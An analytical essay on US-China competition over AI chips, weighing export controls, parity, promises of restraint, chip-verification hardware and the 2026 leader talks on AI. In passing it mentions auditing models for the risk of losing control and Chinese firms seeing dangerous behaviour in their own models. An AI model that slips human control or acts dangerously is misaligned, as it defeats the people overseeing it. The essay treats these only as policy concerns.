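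Much of the disagreement over chips comes from different expectations about AI. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman sort these expectations in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs. They ask whether progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The table covers the four in which China is racing.

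| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is possible** | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them | Controls buy some time, but are useless if China has a good alternative to American hardware |
| **Progress levels off** | Controls still help to slow China, but must not get in the way of American sales elsewhere | Controls help less, and could even be harmful |

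In the other four worlds, China concentrates on using AI widely and copying American advances cheaply. Sullivan and Feldman warn that China could start racing almost overnight if the United States built a superintelligence. They recommend that governments choose the world they think most likely, then check whether a policy would do great harm in any of the others. Sullivan told the New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts".

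Mark MacCarthy used the same framework to defend the decision in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026). MacCarthy argued that the controls made sense in 2022, when many experts expected more data and computing power to keep producing better models. But this approach seemed to have "hit a wall". The leading models had become hard to tell apart, and the Chinese company Zhipu had used only Chinese chips to train one with similar coding ability. MacCarthy argued that if superintelligence was not close, the controls meant giving up the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

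The claim that progress had levelled off was soon out of date. Two months later Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners. By September, Amodei was describing a drastic acceleration as AI did more of the work of building AI, and in November he wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". Anyone who still wants to loosen the controls on MacCarthy's grounds needs a different reason to think that superintelligence is far off.

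Faster progress would not necessarily make it hard for China to catch up. Chinese models were still only months behind late in 2026, which suggests that China can copy most breakthroughs fairly quickly. If so, the world is closest to the top right of the table, where controls delay China but do not decide the contest. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate the other. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the outcome. In a longer contest, a head start of a few months would matter less, and China would have time to build the chip industry it lacks today.

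MacCarthy's commercial case for selling chips does not help the parity argument, because it is strongest when AI is close to an ordinary technology. The parity argument depends on AI being powerful enough to frighten a nuclear-armed state. If AI had levelled off, an American lead would not threaten China much, and Beijing would have no dangerous fear that chip sales could calm. AI's acceleration in 2026 made selling chips more dangerous, but it also gave China more reason to fear being left behind without them.

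## Can a leading state reassure its rival without giving up its lead?

An American lead in AI endangers China only if an American government would use it against China. Washington could therefore try to persuade Beijing that it won't, while keeping its advantage in chips. The United States would give up less this way than by accepting parity, but Beijing would have to trust future American presidents.

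### Promises that must survive a shift in power

The fullest study of this option is *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid a preventive war, including a deliberate balance of AI capabilities, not that it is the best one.

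A rival's fear combines three judgements: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then trample its rivals. Suppose a preventive war would do China a fifth as much harm as being trampled. Attacking then makes sense only if China thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. If it rates each of the three judgements at 60 percent, the combined chance is about 22 percent, so it attacks. Lowering any one of them to 50 percent reduces the combined chance to 18 percent, which is low enough for China to wait.

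In this example, parity and restraint can have the same effect, because chip sales would lower the second estimate and restraint would lower the third. But if China were certain of the first two, restraint alone would have to bring the third below 20 percent, which is why Patell and Guest find that case the hardest.

They describe two obstacles. The first is the commitment problem, which would be unusually severe because a bad reputation or a trade boycott might not hurt a country with such an advantage. The second is that the government that made the promise can change, because new people take office or because having so much power changes the people already there. The table sorts the costs a government could accept to show it is sincere.

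| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to show goodwill | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public promise | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | Deposit with a third party | Only if the deposit exceeds the gain |

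The first two measures prove little because an aggressive government would accept them too. It wants to avoid a preventive war even more than a peaceful one does, since it expects to dominate everyone later. A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary.

Some measures need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. One earlier war powers bill, however, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an AI-enabled attack might fall outside it. The Trump administration also maintained that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran's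 nuclear sites in 2025, which makes this kind of promise harder to believe.

Patell and Guest also consider stronger measures that they call speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States abused its power over other countries. This would reverse the current arrangement, in which Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. But chips worth 10 percent of the American economy would be worth only 1 percent of it if AI made the economy ten times as large. Other ideas are weapons that physically cannot fire first, and a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike. Such mechanisms would need a sensor that reliably recognises an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it.

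The strongest assurance would be AI that could not help the leading state trample its rival. But nobody knows how to make a model reliably refuse such requests, and the rival would also need proof that no secret model existed. A promise of restraint is therefore most believable while Beijing still doubts that a decisive American lead is coming, which is also when Beijing has the least reason to attack. The promise might still be enough if China expected to catch up eventually, because it would only have to last until then.

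### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, each would make its society hard to cripple, by dispersing and protecting data centres, securing power and water systems, and practising how to operate when these systems fail.

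Mazarr considers this closer to Cold War logic than MAIM is, since it relies on the ability to survive an attack and retaliate. It would also reassure Beijing more firmly than a promise. A resilient China could tolerate some uncertainty about American intentions because an attack would be less likely to succeed. The United States would not have to supply that resilience, though it might have to accept that China's data centres would become harder to sabotage.

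Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country disarm the other. He wrote it in early 2026, before the acceleration Amodei described in September. If a lead of a few weeks could grow suddenly, neither resilience nor a promise would do much to reassure the rival.

Mazarr's plan also contains a weak version of parity. He treats investment in "AI equivalence" as a source of mutual confidence, yet American chip controls are meant to put China further behind. A promise not to bomb China's data centres would reassure Beijing less if Washington were also trying to keep chips out of them. Mazarr doesn't say whether the controls would be compatible with his plan.

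### Checking what chips and models do

Both proposals would be more convincing if each country could check what the other was doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA, describe hardware that could help. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could give outsiders a trustworthy record of what the chip had done and block work that broke agreed rules.

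In principle, a guarantee processor could let Washington sell China chips that would not work in training runs above an agreed size. The January rule on H200s relies instead on exporters' certificates and on buyers screening their own remote users. A limit on what the chips are used for would be harder to enforce than a limit on size, because harmless and harmful uses involve much the same computations.

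Conditional sales would reassure Washington more than Beijing. To reassure China about an American lead, the United States would have to put the same devices on its own chips and accept limits on them. Such guarantees could preserve a balance of power even if America had far more compute, but they would be much harder to get through Congress than a condition on exports.

Beijing would also suspect a hidden switch. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a flaw in a chip's protective casing could be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own guarantee processor and every device could contain both. If the two disagreed, the device would lock. They hope this would raise the extra cost only from perhaps 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

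Inspectors would have to supervise production as well. If they examined one finished device in every thousand, the chance of catching a batch of compromised devices would be:

1 − 0.999^n

where n is the number of compromised devices. That gives 10 percent for 100 devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret cluster large enough to train a leading model. It would do little against someone who wanted to steal a finished model, which might take only one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie also want a representative of each major bloc on site at every factory involved. For chips made by TSMC, this could mean Chinese inspectors inside Taiwan's most valuable factories.

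Manufacturers already sell some of the parts, such as security modules and tamper-resistant casings, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, could supply others. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie reported that companies were developing some of the features for commercial reasons. But the complete system was still a proposal, as were the international body to run it and a casing that two hostile governments would both trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. Most of the world's AI chips would lack the device at first, so governments would have to register and track them.

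Testing models before release would be a more modest check. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that independent auditors test both countries' models for hacking ability, help with biological weapons and the risk of losing control. This could calm fears of a careless release, but it would do less to calm fears of domination, because an army could still use a model that had passed every test.

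### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their May meeting in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also began to describe their relationship as one of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that the two governments meant different things by this phrase. In China's official accounts, it covers issues from trade to drug control, so it isn't an agreement about the balance of weapons or AI.

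The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

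*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence", so the wording doesn't show that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense.

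The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "superintelligence". Both report a plan to put "strategic stability" into practice, but neither mentions chips, export controls or military AI.

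The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. Trump had warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

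Human involvement might prevent a war that begins with a machine's mistake, and the incident channel is useful too. But the parity argument is about China's fear that an American president could deliberately use better AI against it, and neither measure would protect China from that.

### What Beijing asks for

Amodei's September essay shows how easily a proposal about safety can alarm the other side. It called for cooperation with China, but also for measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

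The commerce ministry's complaint about "technological hegemony" seems to have come from a statement made three days before the essay appeared, though Stan presented it as an answer to Amodei. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to American accusations about distillation. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and threatened countermeasures, but it also offered talks based on equality and mutual benefit.

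Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the US government, but Chinese readers may not see much difference. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who don't both aim to contain China. An American promise of restraint would have to overcome this suspicion as well.

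Chinese officials ask for an end to restrictions much more often than for equal capability. When the commerce ministry speaks of equality, it means equal treatment in negotiations. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the AI dialogue to focus on export controls and model governance, because trade negotiators run it. Other Chinese commentators expect further controls, which they think will push companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026).

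Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes both positions to each country wanting to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. Ending the controls would remove one chokepoint now, and self-reliance would protect China if Washington reimposed them later. Beijing's decision to keep most of the available H200s off the mainland also suggests that parity isn't its most urgent aim.

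Beijing might want parity without saying so, since asking for it would mean admitting that China is behind. But Mazarr reports that most studies of official Chinese thinking find no expectation of a sudden, decisive disadvantage. Chinese experts tend to see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If that is still true, Beijing doesn't yet have the desperate fear that parity is supposed to relieve. Chips with an American-controlled lock might even add to its worries by giving Washington another chokepoint.

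### Have the controls helped the talks?

During 2026, Washington both loosened and tightened its policies while the talks went on.

| 2026 | American policy | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Eases licensing for the H200 | None announced |
| May | Clarifies that controls cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Leaders agree to a dialogue |
| September | Accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation | First dialogue and agreement on an incident channel |
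| November | Restricts rented compute from the day of the Shenzhen meeting | Leaders discuss human control of AI |

The controls haven't prevented talks. In November 2024, two years after the first sweeping restrictions on AI chips, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But all these agreements required little of either side, and none provides for inspections of data centres.

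It is harder to show that the controls helped. They may have given Beijing a reason to talk, and having trade negotiators in charge makes it easier to exchange chips for other concessions. But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders were also negotiating over tariffs and a trade truce that expires in January. They would probably have met without the controls. No public account of the 2026 talks mentions Washington offering to relax the controls in return for limits on AI, so their value as leverage is untested.

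The controls could become a bigger obstacle if the talks move on to serious limits. Lee asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced compute. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests that Beijing may become more willing to slow down once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Verifying an agreement to slow down would probably require both countries to declare their AI chips. China would then have to reveal hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, which it would be unlikely to do unless Washington first promised not to punish the companies using them.
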